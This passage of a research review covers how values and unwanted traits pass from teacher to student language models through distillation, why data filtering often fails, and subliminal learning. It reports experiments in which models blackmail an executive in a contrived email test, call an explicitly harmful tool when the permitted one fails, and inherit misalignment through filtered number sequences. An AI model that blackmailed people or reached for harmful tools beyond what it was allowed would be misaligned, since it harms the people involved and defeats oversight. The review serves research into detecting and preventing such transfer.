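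The difference also appeared in how the students used software tools. Tang and Yen gave them tasks in which the permitted tool kept failing and a harmful one was available. When the harmful tool's name made the harm explicit, students of the harm-accepting teacher called it more often than students of the harm-avoiding teacher. The pattern was less consistent when the same tool had an innocent-sounding name.

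It is unclear why these gaps are so much larger. The students were bigger and already tuned, the teachers supplied pages of reasoning where many of the survey experiment's teachers supplied one character, and the trait was different. The amount of data probably matters too. *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable* describes students trained only on numbers from a teacher whose system prompt told it to be evil. With more data, the share of unsafe answers rose from 2.0% to 33.7% according to a judge model, and from 3.3% to 38.0% according to human judges.

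The size of a gap is therefore a poor guide to what a different teacher, with more or richer data, would pass on. Its sign is more informative because it shows the direction in which the teacher moved the student. In both experiments, researchers had also deliberately given the teachers a strong leaning, and a production model's values may be weaker or less consistent. Transfer through unrelated data is most reliable when teacher and student have the same starting weights, but here the OLMo students, which came from a different family than their teachers, had the largest gap on the questions from the teachers' training.

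### When values form during training

Most student models learn from a tuned model's written answers through SFT, and a model's values seem to change most at this stage. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tested Llama and Qwen base models at regular intervals during training. They asked 550 open-ended questions on 11 topics, such as "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?", and GPT-4o classified the answers as supporting, neutral or opposing. Two of the researchers checked 100 of these labels and agreed with 92%.

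Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) changed the models' stances quickly. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model trained on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with GPT-3.5, became 38 percentage points more neutral on immigration, and nearly all of that change came in the first 9% of training. The same model trained on Alpaca, a synthetic set of instructions and answers, became only 1 point more neutral but 15 points more supportive. These shifts reflected the training data, since 72.3% of the relevant answers that Bhatia and colleagues sampled from WildChat were neutral and 67% of those from Alpaca were supportive.

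This is the study's closest evidence of the effect of an ordinary commercial teacher, and it fits GPT-3.5's tendency to avoid taking sides. But the two datasets differ in their prompts as well as their answers, so the difference between the students can't be attributed to the teachers alone. The datasets also include exchanges about the test topics, so this is a case of open copying.

Preference optimization on two popular datasets, UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, changed the models less. Bhatia and colleagues describe the change as minimal to none, though their figures include a 27-point rise in support for climate action under one method. They argue that the preferred and rejected answers in these datasets usually differ in length, tone or wording but take much the same position, so the training contains little information about values.

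In one experiment, Qwen2.5-72B wrote a supporting and an opposing answer to each of 9,453 prompts. When training favoured the supporting answers, DPO raised a Llama model's support on immigration by 53 points. PPO, an older reinforcement learning method, left that support unchanged with the same pairs, probably because it strongly penalised drifting from the starting model. DPO can therefore change values when the pairs disagree about them, as they did in Liu and colleagues' experiment. With ordinary preference data, DPO is more likely to preserve what the student learned from its teacher's answers.

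### Removing a learned preference

Liu and colleagues also tried to undo value preferences, but in models trained directly on opinions rather than in distilled students. They started with 11 Llama models whose Democratic agreement scores ranged from 0.00 to 0.99. A second round of SFT brought all 11 to neutrality when 40% to 60% of the answers in the new data were Democratic.

With DPO, balanced data left the models close to where they began. A strongly Republican model needed data with a clear majority of Democratic answers to reach the neutral score of 0.5, and models with stronger initial leanings needed larger majorities. Some models trained with both DPO and GRPO did not reach 0.5 with any mixture. When DPO came first, this happened to 4 of the 11 Llama models, 5 of the 11 Qwen models and 8 of the 11 OLMo models. This order had also amplified its data least, which supports the suspicion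 that it changes a model's answers little in either direction.

A model trained into a new position may also return easily to its old one. Liu and colleagues took Llama models that had become Republican after SFT and Democratic after a second stage, then halved the second stage's changes to the weights. The models switched to the Republican answer on 59% of the questions where they had given the Democratic one. Models whose leaning had stayed the same through both stages switched on 1% or fewer. Two models with the same agreement score can therefore differ in how easily their positions change.

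Tang and Yen provide the best evidence on removing transferred values from distilled students. They applied DPO with general safety data to students of the harm-accepting teacher and to students of the same teacher before its special training. All of the students became more harm-avoiding, but a gap between the two groups remained, falling from 14.6 to 12.8 points for the Qwen student and from 16.6 to 7.0 for the Granite student.

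SFT on safety data nearly eliminated the difference but made every student worse. Each one avoided harm in fewer than 8% of cases, scored lower on exam questions than before and complied with more harmful requests. SFT can overwrite what a student inherited, but the result depends on the new data and is not always what the developer intended.

### Students of commercial models

Commercial models have political leanings that a student could inherit. *PoliticsBench* (2026) tested eight models in multi-turn role-play conversations and placed them on a scale from −100 (most conservative) to +100 (most liberal). Seven scored between 19 and 39. The eighth, Grok, averaged about −8, which was not significantly different from zero. If most available teachers lean left, two students with different teachers could both move left with no gap between them.

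There is little direct evidence on such students. *Measuring Algorithmic Partisanship via Zero-Shot Classification and Its Implications on Political Discourse* (2025) gives political bias scores for six models, including DeepSeek-R1 and a Llama model that DeepSeek distilled from R1. The student scored lower than R1 and slightly higher than Claude Opus. The paper did not test a Llama model without the distillation, so the student's score could come entirely from Llama. R1's high score came largely from stock replies on subjects sensitive to the Chinese government. Whether students inherit those replies is a separate question about censorship.

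*Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) varied the teacher more directly. Several commercial models wrote training documents from the same template, and the researchers scored the models trained on them for compassion towards animals. They suggest that Gemini kept more of the compassionate content because its developers had trained it for a broad range of tasks, whereas models specialised for reasoning or speed may drop it. Differences in writing quality could also explain the result. The documents also dealt openly with the value being tested.

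Data slanted on only one subject falls between open advocacy and pure arithmetic. In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on answers to 200 economics questions, produced with help from a stronger model. Right-leaning answers moved GPT-4.1 to the right on subjects such as criminal justice and the environment, and left-leaning answers moved it to the left. Its answers to control questions, such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing or tedious, barely changed. Placing five of the training examples in the prompt shifted its answers in the same direction, but by less.

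The right-leaning model's extremity score rose from 0.09 to 0.28 on prompts that invited hard-right views and from 0.11 to 0.31 on prompts that invited hard-left views, so not all of the change was a move along the political scale. As a control, Graham and colleagues wrote balanced answers to the same economics questions. The model trained on them still ended up to the right of the original GPT-4.1, so the slant of the answers does not account for all of the right-leaning model's shift.

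## Traits that survive filtering

A developer who knows that a teacher model has an unwanted trait can try to keep it out of the student's training data. A judge model flags the teacher's answers that show the trait, the developer deletes them, and the student trains on the rest. In several experiments from 2026, the student acquired the trait anyway. Replacing the flagged answers with answers from another model worked much better than deleting them.

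### One set of prompts, four sets of answers

Google DeepMind's *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties* gave good reason to expect filtering to work. It reports that the base versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, after SFT alone, behaved much like the released models on a range of safety tests. Reinforcement learning had apparently added little, so the SFT data was the natural place to remove unwanted traits.

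In June 2026, Google DeepMind reported that filtering these data often works poorly, and studied three traits to find out why. The first is Gemini's tendency to express distress when a user repeatedly tells it that it is wrong. Google's models have become "somewhat famous" for this, according to the newsletter Import AI (2026). A judge model rated this negative emotion from 0 to 10. The second trait is expressing doubt that the year is 2026, which the researchers measured with 800 requests to summarise documents dated 2026. The third is blackmail in a contrived test, where a model handles a company's email and can use messages revealing an executive's affair as leverage.

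The student was always the pre-SFT version of Gemini 3 Flash. It trained on 10,000 prompts drawn at random from the SFT data of Olmo 3, an open model that does not show these traits. Only the source of the answers varied. One set kept the original answers, which QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1 had written. The other three sets used new answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.5 or GLM 5.1.

The student trained on Gemini's answers doubted the date and committed blackmail, while the one trained on Olmo's answers largely did neither. Students of Kimi and GLM also moved toward their teachers' scores. The student trained on Olmo's answers noticed the opportunity for blackmail only slightly less often than the others but was the least likely to take it, so its low blackmail rate wasn't due to a lack of ability.

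Students matched their teachers only loosely, doubting the date less but blackmailing more. The researchers conclude that students do not simply absorb whatever traits the teacher has.

Negative emotion, by contrast, fell when the student trained on Olmo's prompts instead of Gemini's own SFT prompts, and with Olmo's prompts it hardly depended on which model had answered them. Gemini's SFT prompts may draw out frustrated answers that Olmo's prompts do not. The student's earlier training also seems to matter, since Gemini 3 Flash remained more negative than Olmo after SFT on Olmo data.

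### Deleting answers and replacing them

The researchers then mixed the two sets of answers. When they chose prompts at random, doubt about the date rose smoothly with the share of them answered by Gemini. Blackmail seemed to appear at a smaller share, though those results were noisier.

They also tried targeted mixtures. In 734 of the 10,000 prompts, the Gemini or Olmo answer mentioned a date, and in 540 one of the answers involved role-play. Changing the answers to the date prompts had the following effect on doubt about the date:

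| Date prompts | All other prompts | Does the student doubt the date? |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini's answers | Olmo's answers | Yes |
| Olmo's answers | Gemini's answers | No |
| Deleted | Gemini's answers | Yes, almost as much as before |
| Deleted | Olmo's answers | No |

Blackmail followed the same pattern with the role-play prompts. Gemini's answers to about 5% of the prompts were enough to produce it. Replacing those answers removed it, but deleting the prompts had almost no effect.

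The job offer example from earlier sections suggests why. Suppose a teacher puts family first in many kinds of answer, and the developer deletes every answer about jobs. When a user asks the student about a job, it still has to answer, and what it learned from the teacher's other answers points towards family. If the developer instead replaces the job answers with ones from a model that favours income, the student also learns from direct examples of the opposite advice, which deletion alone doesn't provide.

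Replacement is therefore a stronger intervention than filtering, as the researchers acknowledge. Its success does not mean that the trait came only from the replaced answers. If it had, deleting those answers would have worked too.

Blackmail was also easier to introduce than doubt about the date. Using Gemini's answers to just 89 safety-dataset prompts that one of the models had refused raised the blackmail rate. The researchers suggest that Gemini blackmails because it readily plays roles, so a student that learns to role-play also learns to blackmail. A filter that targets blackmail would likely keep harmless role-play, such as an answer written in a pirate's voice.

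### A replication across model families

Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash come from the same developer, so the effect may depend on a close relationship between teacher and student. In July 2026, an independent researcher ran similar experiments with open models from different developers, using 20,000 prompts sampled from the same Olmo mixture.

In the blackmail test, the teacher was Google's Gemma 4 31B, which blackmailed in nearly every run. The student was Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super, a 120-billion-parameter model already tuned for chat.

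| Training data | Student's blackmail rate |
|---|---|
| None | 4.7% |
| All of Gemma's answers | 25.8% |
| Gemma's answers, role-play prompts deleted | 26.2% |
| Gemma's answers, role-play prompts answered by Qwen3.5-9B | 8.7% |

The role-play prompts made up only 4.2% of the data, but replacing Gemma's answers to them removed about four-fifths of the increase. The student still blackmailed more often than Qwen3.5-9B, which did so in 2.0% of runs. Some of the increase might come from fine-tuning in general, but the sharp drop after such a small change points to Gemma's answers.

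Two other students did not pick up the blackmail. The base version of Qwen3.5-9B blackmailed in at most 1% of runs after training on Gemma's answers, which makes it a real exception. In one transcript, it dismissed the emails about the affair as personal. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model blackmailed in 1 of 30 runs, but nearly half of its answers degenerated into gibberish, so this test could hardly have detected transfer.

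Negative emotion did depend on the teacher in this replication. The base version of Qwen3.5-9B showed more distress after learning from Gemma 3 27B than from Llama 3.1 70B, and differences in answer length did not explain the gap. The student's distress was milder than the teacher's, but it persisted after a filter removed every example rated 1 or higher out of 10 for negative emotion. The researcher then deleted every example that any of three judging passes had flagged, which raised the number of deleted examples from 1,011 to 1,988. The student's average score fell only from 0.68 to 0.63, and the ranges across training runs overlapped.

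The two studies may disagree about negative emotion because they used different students. If Gemini 3 Flash already tended to express distress before SFT, a new teacher would change it less than it would change a Qwen model. The teachers also differed, and Gemma 3 27B is among the models known to express the most distress. Testing both students with the same teachers would help separate these explanations.

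The replication also covered Chinese censorship. Its teacher, Qwen3.5-9B, often refuses to answer questions about subjects such as Tiananmen Square and the Uyghurs, or repeats official claims about them. The researcher compared answers to 90 such questions with a list of documented facts and measured the share of these facts that each model actively denied. Qwen denied about 44%, while Llama 3.2 3B denied about 1% before training. After Llama trained on Qwen's answers, with China-related examples deleted, it denied about 35%. The filter flagged only 4 of the 20,000 examples.

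The researcher then added 660 prompts about China. The student's denial rate rose to 48% when Qwen answered them and fell to about 5% when the more honest Gemma 3 27B did.

The jump from 1% to 35% probably overstates how much the student inherited from its teacher. The 1% is a base model's score, and a model of this size may state falsehoods about any country once it starts answering confidently. The comparison between the two sets of 660 answers is stronger evidence, because only the teacher differed. Those prompts were openly about China, though, so the comparison shows that a developer can correct the behaviour directly, but not how the behaviour got through the filter.

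### When better detection helps

Filtering might fail because the judge model picks the wrong examples. Rosser and Lee, in *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, tested this with about 25,000 examples from Olmo 3's SFT data and seven behaviours, including using bold type, leaning liberal and telling users that their feelings are valid. They ranked the examples in several ways: a judge model read the text, classifiers examined the model's internal activity, and a statistical method estimated each example's influence on the behaviour.

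Deleting the top-ranked 10% or 25% of examples generally reduced a behaviour no more than deleting the same number at random. Refusal of harmful requests was the main exception. Fewer than 0.2% of the examples combined "valid" with a word such as "feeling" or "concern", yet deleting 10% of the data did not make the model validate feelings any less.

The same ranking methods worked on an easier problem. Rosser and Lee mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice, which can make a model misbehave on other subjects, with 6,000 ordinary conversations. A model trained on the whole mixture gave misaligned answers 18.7% of the time. Removing a random half of the mixture lowered this to 13.9%. Removing the half that a judge model ranked worst lowered it to zero, because that half contained 97.3% of the risky examples.

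Targeted changes to preference data can also reduce unwanted behaviour. Goodfire's *Probe-based data attribution* examined a harmful behaviour that appeared in Olmo 2 during DPO. The researchers ranked the training pairs and either deleted the top 30,000 or swapped their preferred and rejected answers. Both changes reduced harmful responses.

Filtering therefore seems to work when a separable group of examples causes the behaviour. No such group caused the broad habits in Olmo 3. Training on coding problems alone produced a liberal lean and a tendency to present both sides, though it did not increase refusals.

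These results come from a low-budget imitation of Olmo's training. Only 49% of the resulting model's answers were usable as assistant responses, compared with 98% for the released model. One surprising finding is also in doubt. Rosser and Lee stripped the bold markers from their training data and saw no drop in the model's use of bold type, but a reader who quickly repeated the experiment reported that removing the markers from the right examples did reduce it.

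### A censored teacher and an uncensored student

Also in July 2026, the AI company CTGT reported that political censorship did not pass from teacher to student when it used DeepSeek V4 Flash to improve the financial reasoning of GPT-OSS-120B, an American open model (Yu, Mamidanna and Gorlla, 2026, *What a Distilled Model Inherits From Its Teacher*). CTGT has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells distilled models to financial firms. Semafor reported in *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* that CTGT does not use Chinese models in the products it ships.

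The test used 152 pairs of questions, each matching a subject sensitive in China with a similar one from elsewhere. DeepSeek blamed the Great Leap Forward famine on the weather and mismanagement and declined to give a death toll. It named Stalin and forced collectivisation when asked about the Soviet famine in Ukraine, and estimated three to five million dead. Four judge models from different American companies scored each answer for censorship on a scale from 0 to 100. The difference in scores within a pair measures selective avoidance, since a generally vague model would score badly on both questions.

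On the 76 pairs about core political subjects, the average difference was 45.5 points for DeepSeek and 0.4 for the original GPT-OSS-120B. The difference was −1.4 for the student trained with DeepSeek's help and 0.3 for a control student that used its own hints. With the original model standing in for an uncensored teacher, the transfer ratio is about −0.04, which is effectively zero.

The test might miss a small effect. The transfer ratios in Liu and colleagues' survey experiment, between 0.02 and 0.13, would shift scores here by only 1 to 6 points. Two 20-billion-parameter versions of GPT-OSS differed by 6.9 points on this test, even though neither had a Chinese teacher. That comparison used only about half as many valid pairs, so the larger models' scores should vary less.

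The student also received very little data from DeepSeek. In *Show HN*, a post about the study, the founder, cgorlla, explains that the method inserts a hint where the student's reasoning goes wrong and then trains on the next 100 tokens of the corrected continuation. The data included 220 training prompts and 176 of these on-policy examples, which at 100 tokens each would total about 17,600 tokens. In the replication's experiment on negative emotion, the teacher wrote about 18 million tokens, roughly a thousand times as many.

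Accounts differ on how much of the text came from DeepSeek. Yu and colleagues refer to training on "DeepSeek's continuations". Penligent's *AI Model Distillation Safety*, a summary by a security vendor, instead describes DeepSeek as writing only the hints and the student as writing the continuations. If the summary is right, the student may never have trained directly on DeepSeek's prose.

Later work suggests that the content of the hints matters little. In *How Much Does the Hint Matter*, Yu and Gorlla (2026) used a related method in which GPT-OSS-20B wrote its own hints about finance problems, such as that a landlord's vacancy losses apply only to rent from apartments. These specific hints improved on the base model by 3.0 percentage points, while generic feedback, such as a remark that the mistake was conceptual, improved on it by 3.4. If a hint's content barely affects what the student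 learns about finance, it is unlikely to transmit a view of Tiananmen Square.

The two censorship experiments differ in almost every respect:

| | Independent replication | Yu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | Qwen3.5-9B | DeepSeek V4 Flash |
| Student | Llama 3.2 3B, a base model | GPT-OSS-120B, already tuned |
| Training prompts | 20,000 on many subjects | 220 on finance |
| Trained text | Full answers | Mainly short corrections after an error |
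| Test | Documented facts denied | Gap between sensitive and control questions |
| Result | Denials rose from 1% to about 35% | No significant change |

A base model has to learn how to behave as an assistant from the teacher's answers, whereas GPT-OSS-120B already had its own way of answering political questions. But prior tuning does not always prevent a student from learning the teacher's traits, since Nemotron had also been tuned and still learned to blackmail. The amount and variety of the teacher's text probably also matter, but no experiment has varied these factors one at a time.

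Readers of the founder's post objected that training on finance could not plausibly have changed answers about Chinese politics. The founder replied that most companies distil for similarly narrow tasks, which makes the result useful to them. The result does not support the claim in Semafor's headline that censorship can be undone, because GPT-OSS-120B was uncensored on these subjects before training. CTGT planned to test a student from a Chinese model family next.

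### What gets past the filter

Filters may miss mild traces of a trait. A judge that deletes openly distressed answers could leave thousands with a slightly gloomy tone. In the replication, 93% of the extra examples flagged by the stricter filter never scored above 2 out of 10, so the line between examples with and without the trait was unclear. Removing them barely helped, which makes it less likely that a somewhat stricter filter would solve the problem, but some traces could still be too faint for any judge to flag. With censorship, the traces may not mention China at all. Early follow-up work suggests that answers about politics in general may transmit the trait.

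Another explanation is that training on a large set of answers may lead the student model to adopt the character of an assistant that would plausibly have written them all, including habits the answers don't show. Removing one habit from the data would then have little effect, because the remaining answers still fit the same character.

The evidence weakens the simplest versions of this idea. When the independent researcher deleted every answer that mentioned Google, Gemma or related names, the student stopped identifying itself as Gemma but remained just as distressed. This is evidence against the explanation that the student learns it is Gemma and then imitates what it has read about Google's distressed models. Overall resemblance to Gemini can't by itself explain Google DeepMind's results either, because the three traits responded differently to the same changes.

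A looser version of this explanation remains plausible. Rosser and Lee suggest that Olmo had learned several assistant characters before SFT, from earlier training that included instructions and worked reasoning, and that almost any chat data could bring them out. Among usable answers, the model showed some of the behaviours as often before SFT as after it. The increase in blackmail after a few refusals were changed also fits, since both could belong to one character. Unrelated changes did not affect doubt about the date in the same way. If some habits change together and others change alone, the explanation needs to predict which ones will do so, and it does not yet do this.

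A student might also fall back on its pretraining when the SFT data leave a gap. This may explain negative emotion in Gemini, where the teacher hardly mattered, but it does not fit blackmail or doubt about the date. If pretraining filled the gap left by the deleted date prompts, the student should behave the same way whichever teacher answered the remaining prompts. Instead, it doubted the date after training on Gemini's remaining answers but not after training on Olmo's, so its behaviour in the gap came from the teacher's answers to other prompts.

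Hidden signals in the text are another possibility. They are unlikely to be subliminal learning as Anthropic describes it, which requires teacher and student to share a base model. But phantom transfer, a related effect studied by Draganov, Dur and Bhongade (2026), can cross between models. In Tang and Yen's experiment with harm-accepting and harm-avoiding teachers, the students also had different base models from their teachers.

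To find the tokens responsible, Tang and Yen gave both teachers the same partial answer and checked whether the teachers chose the same next token. They disagreed at about 2% of positions, often on ordinary words such as "how" or "rather". Excluding those positions from training reduced the difference in harm avoidance between the two teachers' students from 23.5 to 9.5 points for Granite and from 27.7 to 19.6 for Qwen. Excluding the same number of random positions did not consistently reduce the difference.

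So a small part of the text accounted for much of the effect, in words that no content filter would flag. Those words cannot be the only cause, because a difference remained without them and the effect survived when another model rewrote the answers. Finding these words' positions required two teachers trained in opposite directions from the same model, and a developer using an ordinary commercial teacher has no second model like this for comparison.

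## Hidden signals between models with the same starting weights

In subliminal learning, a student model picks up a teacher model's trait from data that has no visible connection to that trait. In the best-known case, a teacher that prefers owls generates lists of numbers, and a student trained on those lists comes to prefer owls too.

An imperfect filter can produce a similar result if it misses content associated with the trait. Suppose a teacher that loves owls answers questions about gardening, and a judge deletes every answer that mentions birds. The remaining answers may still often mention dusk, silence and old barns. Any student could learn something about owls from those associations, and a patient reader might notice them too. Subliminal learning in the strict sense depends on patterns that have no such meaning and that only a closely related model links to the trait. Testing a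 student built from a different model helps distinguish the two, because that student should pick up leaked associations but not the subliminal signal.

### Owls and number sequences

In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4.1 nano a system prompt (an instruction that precedes the conversation) saying that it loved owls. They asked it to continue sequences such as "285, 574, 384" and kept only the completions that consisted entirely of numbers in the required format. They then trained a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 nano on those completions, without the owl prompt. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) reports that this copy chose owls as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than the baseline.

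Cloud and colleagues compared this student with the original model and with a student trained on numbers that GPT-4.1 nano wrote without the owl prompt. The second comparison shows that training on just any list of numbers doesn't make a model prefer owls. The effect also appeared with other animals, with trees, and when the teacher wrote code or mathematical reasoning instead of numbers. It was less consistent in open models. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that Cloud and colleagues found it in Qwen2.5-7B for only four animals (cat, penguin, panda and phoenix).

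A more worrying version of the experiment used a misaligned teacher. Researchers had fine-tuned it to write insecure code, and it then misbehaved on unrelated subjects too. Students trained on numbers it generated became misaligned, even after Cloud and colleagues removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. The same happened to students trained on the teacher's mathematical reasoning, even though Cloud and colleagues kept only correct solutions with harmless reasoning. Students of aligned teachers did not become misaligned.

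Leaked associations are unlikely to explain the effect. Cloud and colleagues read many of the examples, asked models to classify them, and put them in a model's prompt to see whether the model could work out the trait. None of these methods detected the trait reliably. Numbers from a GPT-4.1 nano teacher had no reliable effect on a Qwen2.5 student, and traits did not transfer reliably between most pairs of different GPT models. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o did influence each other, probably because OpenAI trained both from the same earlier model.

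Gisler and colleagues got a similar result with ordinary sentences. Their teacher, again GPT-4.1 nano, paraphrased sentences about subjects such as microscopes without changing the meaning, and a judge discarded unfaithful versions. A student of the dolphin-loving teacher chose dolphins 19.1 points more often than a student of a neutral teacher. The gap was 11.1 points for eagles and 3.6 points for owls, though the owl result could be chance. The gaps hardly changed when every sentence insulted the animal. A dolphin-loving teacher that paraphrased claims such as "Dolphins are vicious bullies" still raised its student's preference for dolphins by 18.1 points. The neutral teacher's paraphrases of the same insults had no significant effect, so mentioning dolphins often was not enough to create the preference.

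Cloud and colleagues published a version of their study in *Nature* in 2026. According to Nature Asia, they acknowledge that favourite animals and trees are simple traits and that more complex ones need further study.

### Learning digits from noise

The effect also occurs outside language models. Cloud and colleagues took a small network that recognises handwritten digits and added a few extra outputs that had no task. Training the teacher to classify digits with its ten ordinary outputs also changed the extra ones, because both depend on the same hidden layers. A student with the same random starting weights then learned to match only the teacher's extra outputs, using only images of noise. It could afterwards classify real digits, though it had never trained on one. The student in Hinton and colleagues' experiment with the missing 3s had at least seen other digits.

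Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, repeated the experiment with six extra outputs. They focused on quantum networks but also tested ordinary ones, and the students came close to the teacher's accuracy in most settings. Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, explain that noise works better than real images because it exercises all of the shared layers, while real images resemble one another and exercise only part of them. More extra outputs also help, since each one gives the student another view of those layers.

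### Why a shared start pulls the student toward the teacher

Cloud and colleagues proved that one small enough training step on a teacher's output cannot move the student away from the teacher, provided the two began with the same weights. Zhang and Chen set out the core of the argument. Let $\theta_0$ be the shared starting weights. Giving the teacher its trait moves it to $\theta_0 + \Delta$, while the student remains at $\theta_0$. For any input, let $J$ record how much each output changes when each weight changes slightly. If $\Delta$ is small, the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about $J\Delta$. The student takes one gradient step of size $\eta$ to reduce the squared difference, which changes its weights by

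$$\delta = \eta\, J^{\top} J \Delta.$$

The overlap between this step and the teacher's own movement is

$$\delta \cdot \Delta = \eta\, \lVert J\Delta \rVert^2 \ge 0.$$

A squared length cannot be negative, so the student's step cannot point away from the teacher. The overlap is zero only if the teacher's movement leaves its outputs on this input unchanged. The argument holds whatever the input is about, so number sequences or noise can work as training data.

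A student that moves closer to the teacher's weights does not necessarily acquire the teacher's trait. If the teacher acquired the trait through a single small gradient step, then $\Delta$ points in the direction that strengthens the trait fastest, and any step with a positive component along $\Delta$ strengthens it too. For a language model trained on sampled text, the result holds only on average, because a single sample can push the student the other way.

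In a simple example, the models have only two weights. Teacher and student start at (0, 0), and the trait moves the teacher to (3, 1). If the output on some prompt is the first weight minus the second, the teacher outputs 2 and the student outputs 0. With a step size of 0.5, the student moves to (1, −1), and its distance from the teacher falls from 3.16 to 2.83. The second weight moves away from the teacher's, but the change in the first makes up for it. If the output were instead the first weight minus three times the second, both models would output 0 and the student would not move.

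In the same example, the student can move away from the teacher when the theorem's conditions aren't met. With a step size of 2, the student lands at (4, −4), which is 5.1 from the teacher and further away than where it started. Different starting weights can also reverse the direction in which the student moves. In a different network, the same prompt might output the second weight minus the first. To raise its output from 0 to 2, that student would move to (−1, 1), and its distance from the teacher would grow to 4.

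Suppose the trait depends only on the second weight. The student that moved to (1, −1) is closer to the teacher overall but has less of the trait than it started with. This can happen when the teacher has trained for many steps, because $\Delta$ then includes everything else that training changed.

The theorem also covers only the student's first step, while real students take thousands, each from a point where $J$ is slightly different. In Zhang and Chen's digit experiments, the student did better as the teacher moved further from the shared starting weights, but only up to a point. After that, the student could match the extra outputs in ways that had little to do with digits.

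The theorem also gives no minimum size for the effect. Zhang and Chen measured the effect in a network that classified both digits and clothing. They taught the teacher to confuse trousers with sandals, then trained the student only on the teacher's ordinary outputs for digits. A very narrow network inherited about 41% of the teacher's confusion, and wider ones inherited less. Two convolutional networks, a design common in image recognition, inherited almost none. Shared starting weights therefore help transmit a trait only if the outputs the student trains on depend on the weights that hold the trait.

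### How much has to be shared

The theorem covers only models with the same starting weights, so it does not rule out transfer between models with different ones. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* tested for such transfer with Pythia, a family of small models that comes in versions with different random starting weights and different orders of training data. Teachers with a favourite animal wrote number sequences, and the researchers counted how many students trained on them gave that animal a higher probability than any control student did. The gains below are medians over those students alone, so the typical gain over all students was smaller.

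| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among these, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different initial weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different sizes (160 and 410 million parameters) | 18% | 1.9 |

Even the lower counts were far above chance, so a shared start is not strictly necessary, though it makes the effect much larger. "Initial weights" here means the random numbers a model has before it reads any text. Models that share only these can become very different during pretraining, and in a second family, OLMo, sharing them brought no clear benefit when the training text differed. The most important factor seems to be that the teacher and student are the same model just before the teacher acquires its trait.

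Researchers also disagree about which features of the numbers carry the signal. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) cites earlier findings that shuffling the numbers within answers destroys the signal, and argues that the teacher behaves much like a random network, turning its bias into arbitrary patterns that only a copy of the same network can trace back to that bias. The Pythia researchers found a simpler signal in how often the teacher used each number. When they replaced the teacher's numbers with independent random draws that matched only those frequencies, 40% to 92% of the transfer remained in Pythia, but only 5% to 36% in OLMo. The earlier experiments used models already tuned for chat, so the signal may take different forms in different models.

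### The steering-vector account

As a language model reads a text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. A steering vector is a fixed list of numbers that researchers add to the activations to change the model's behaviour in a particular way. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) argue in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* that a prompt such as "You love cats" affects the teacher much like a steering vector, and that the student learns a similar vector from the number sequences the teacher writes.

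They estimated the teacher's vector by averaging the difference in its activations with and without the cat prompt. When they removed this vector while the teacher was writing numbers, its students acquired almost none of the preference, even with the prompt still in place. Students did acquire the preference when they dropped the prompt and added the vector instead. Training had shifted the students' activations in nearly the same direction as the vector, and undoing that shift removed more than half of the preference.

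The account also predicts which traits will transfer. Blank and colleagues tried 16 animals and found that students tended to acquire the preferences that a steering vector could produce directly. Neither the vector nor the training had an effect for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes or frogs. The account offers a reason why transfer fails between different models, too. A vector has an obvious effect on what a model writes about cats but an arbitrary effect on the numbers it generates, so once a filter has left only numbers, another model cannot connect them to cats.

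Blank and colleagues do not think the vector fully explains the student's preference, since adding it to an untrained Qwen model did not fully reproduce that preference. The conference abstract of *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* reports that students of steered teachers imitate the steering vector but students of prompted teachers do not. This conflicts with Blank and colleagues' main result, which concerns prompted teachers. The studies used partly different models, but nobody has yet reconciled their results.

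It is also unclear whether students acquire a preference. Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, trained students on numbers from teachers that loved or hated cats. When asked which animal they loved, students of the cat-loving teacher named a cat in 42% of answers and students of the cat-hating teacher in 39%, compared with 8% for the original model. The students had apparently learned that cats were important but not whether to like them. But students of a teacher that loved the colour crimson named it as their favourite 65% of the time, compared with only 3% for students of a teacher that hated it.

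Much of the evidence does not separate preference from association, because most experiments use only teachers with positive preferences. A student that says "owl" more often may have a stronger association with owls rather than a preference for them. The distinction could matter a great deal for a trait such as caution, since a student with only a stronger association with danger might become either more careful or more reckless. Amjith and colleagues tested only traits that can appear in pictures.

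### The dispute over low-rank training

Most of these students learned through low-rank fine-tuning (LoRA), which freezes the model's original weights and trains a small correction to each weight matrix. The rank is the number of independent directions in which the correction can change the matrix, so a low rank limits the changes training can make.

Nief and colleagues argue that subliminal learning is a by-product of low-rank fine-tuning. In their experiments with Qwen2.5-7B, the preference for cats was strongest at rank 8, where the student named cats in 39% of answers, up from 9.5% before training. At rank 128, it named them in only 1.4%. Preferences for other animals peaked at other ranks, and ordinary fine-tuning of all the weights did not transfer the preferences. The effect also depended heavily on the system prompt. At rank 32, the student of a teacher that preferred wolves mentioned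 them in 50.4% of answers when given the same system prompt as in training, but in only 12.9% with no system prompt, close to the 8.9% before training.

Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, dispute Nief and colleagues' finding that transfer rises and then falls as rank increases. Nief and colleagues used the same learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, for every rank, but low ranks need larger steps. When Feng and colleagues tuned the learning rate for each rank, transfer fell steadily as rank increased. With 25,800 number sequences, a rank-1 student named the cat as its favourite animal 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a student whose weights were all trained.

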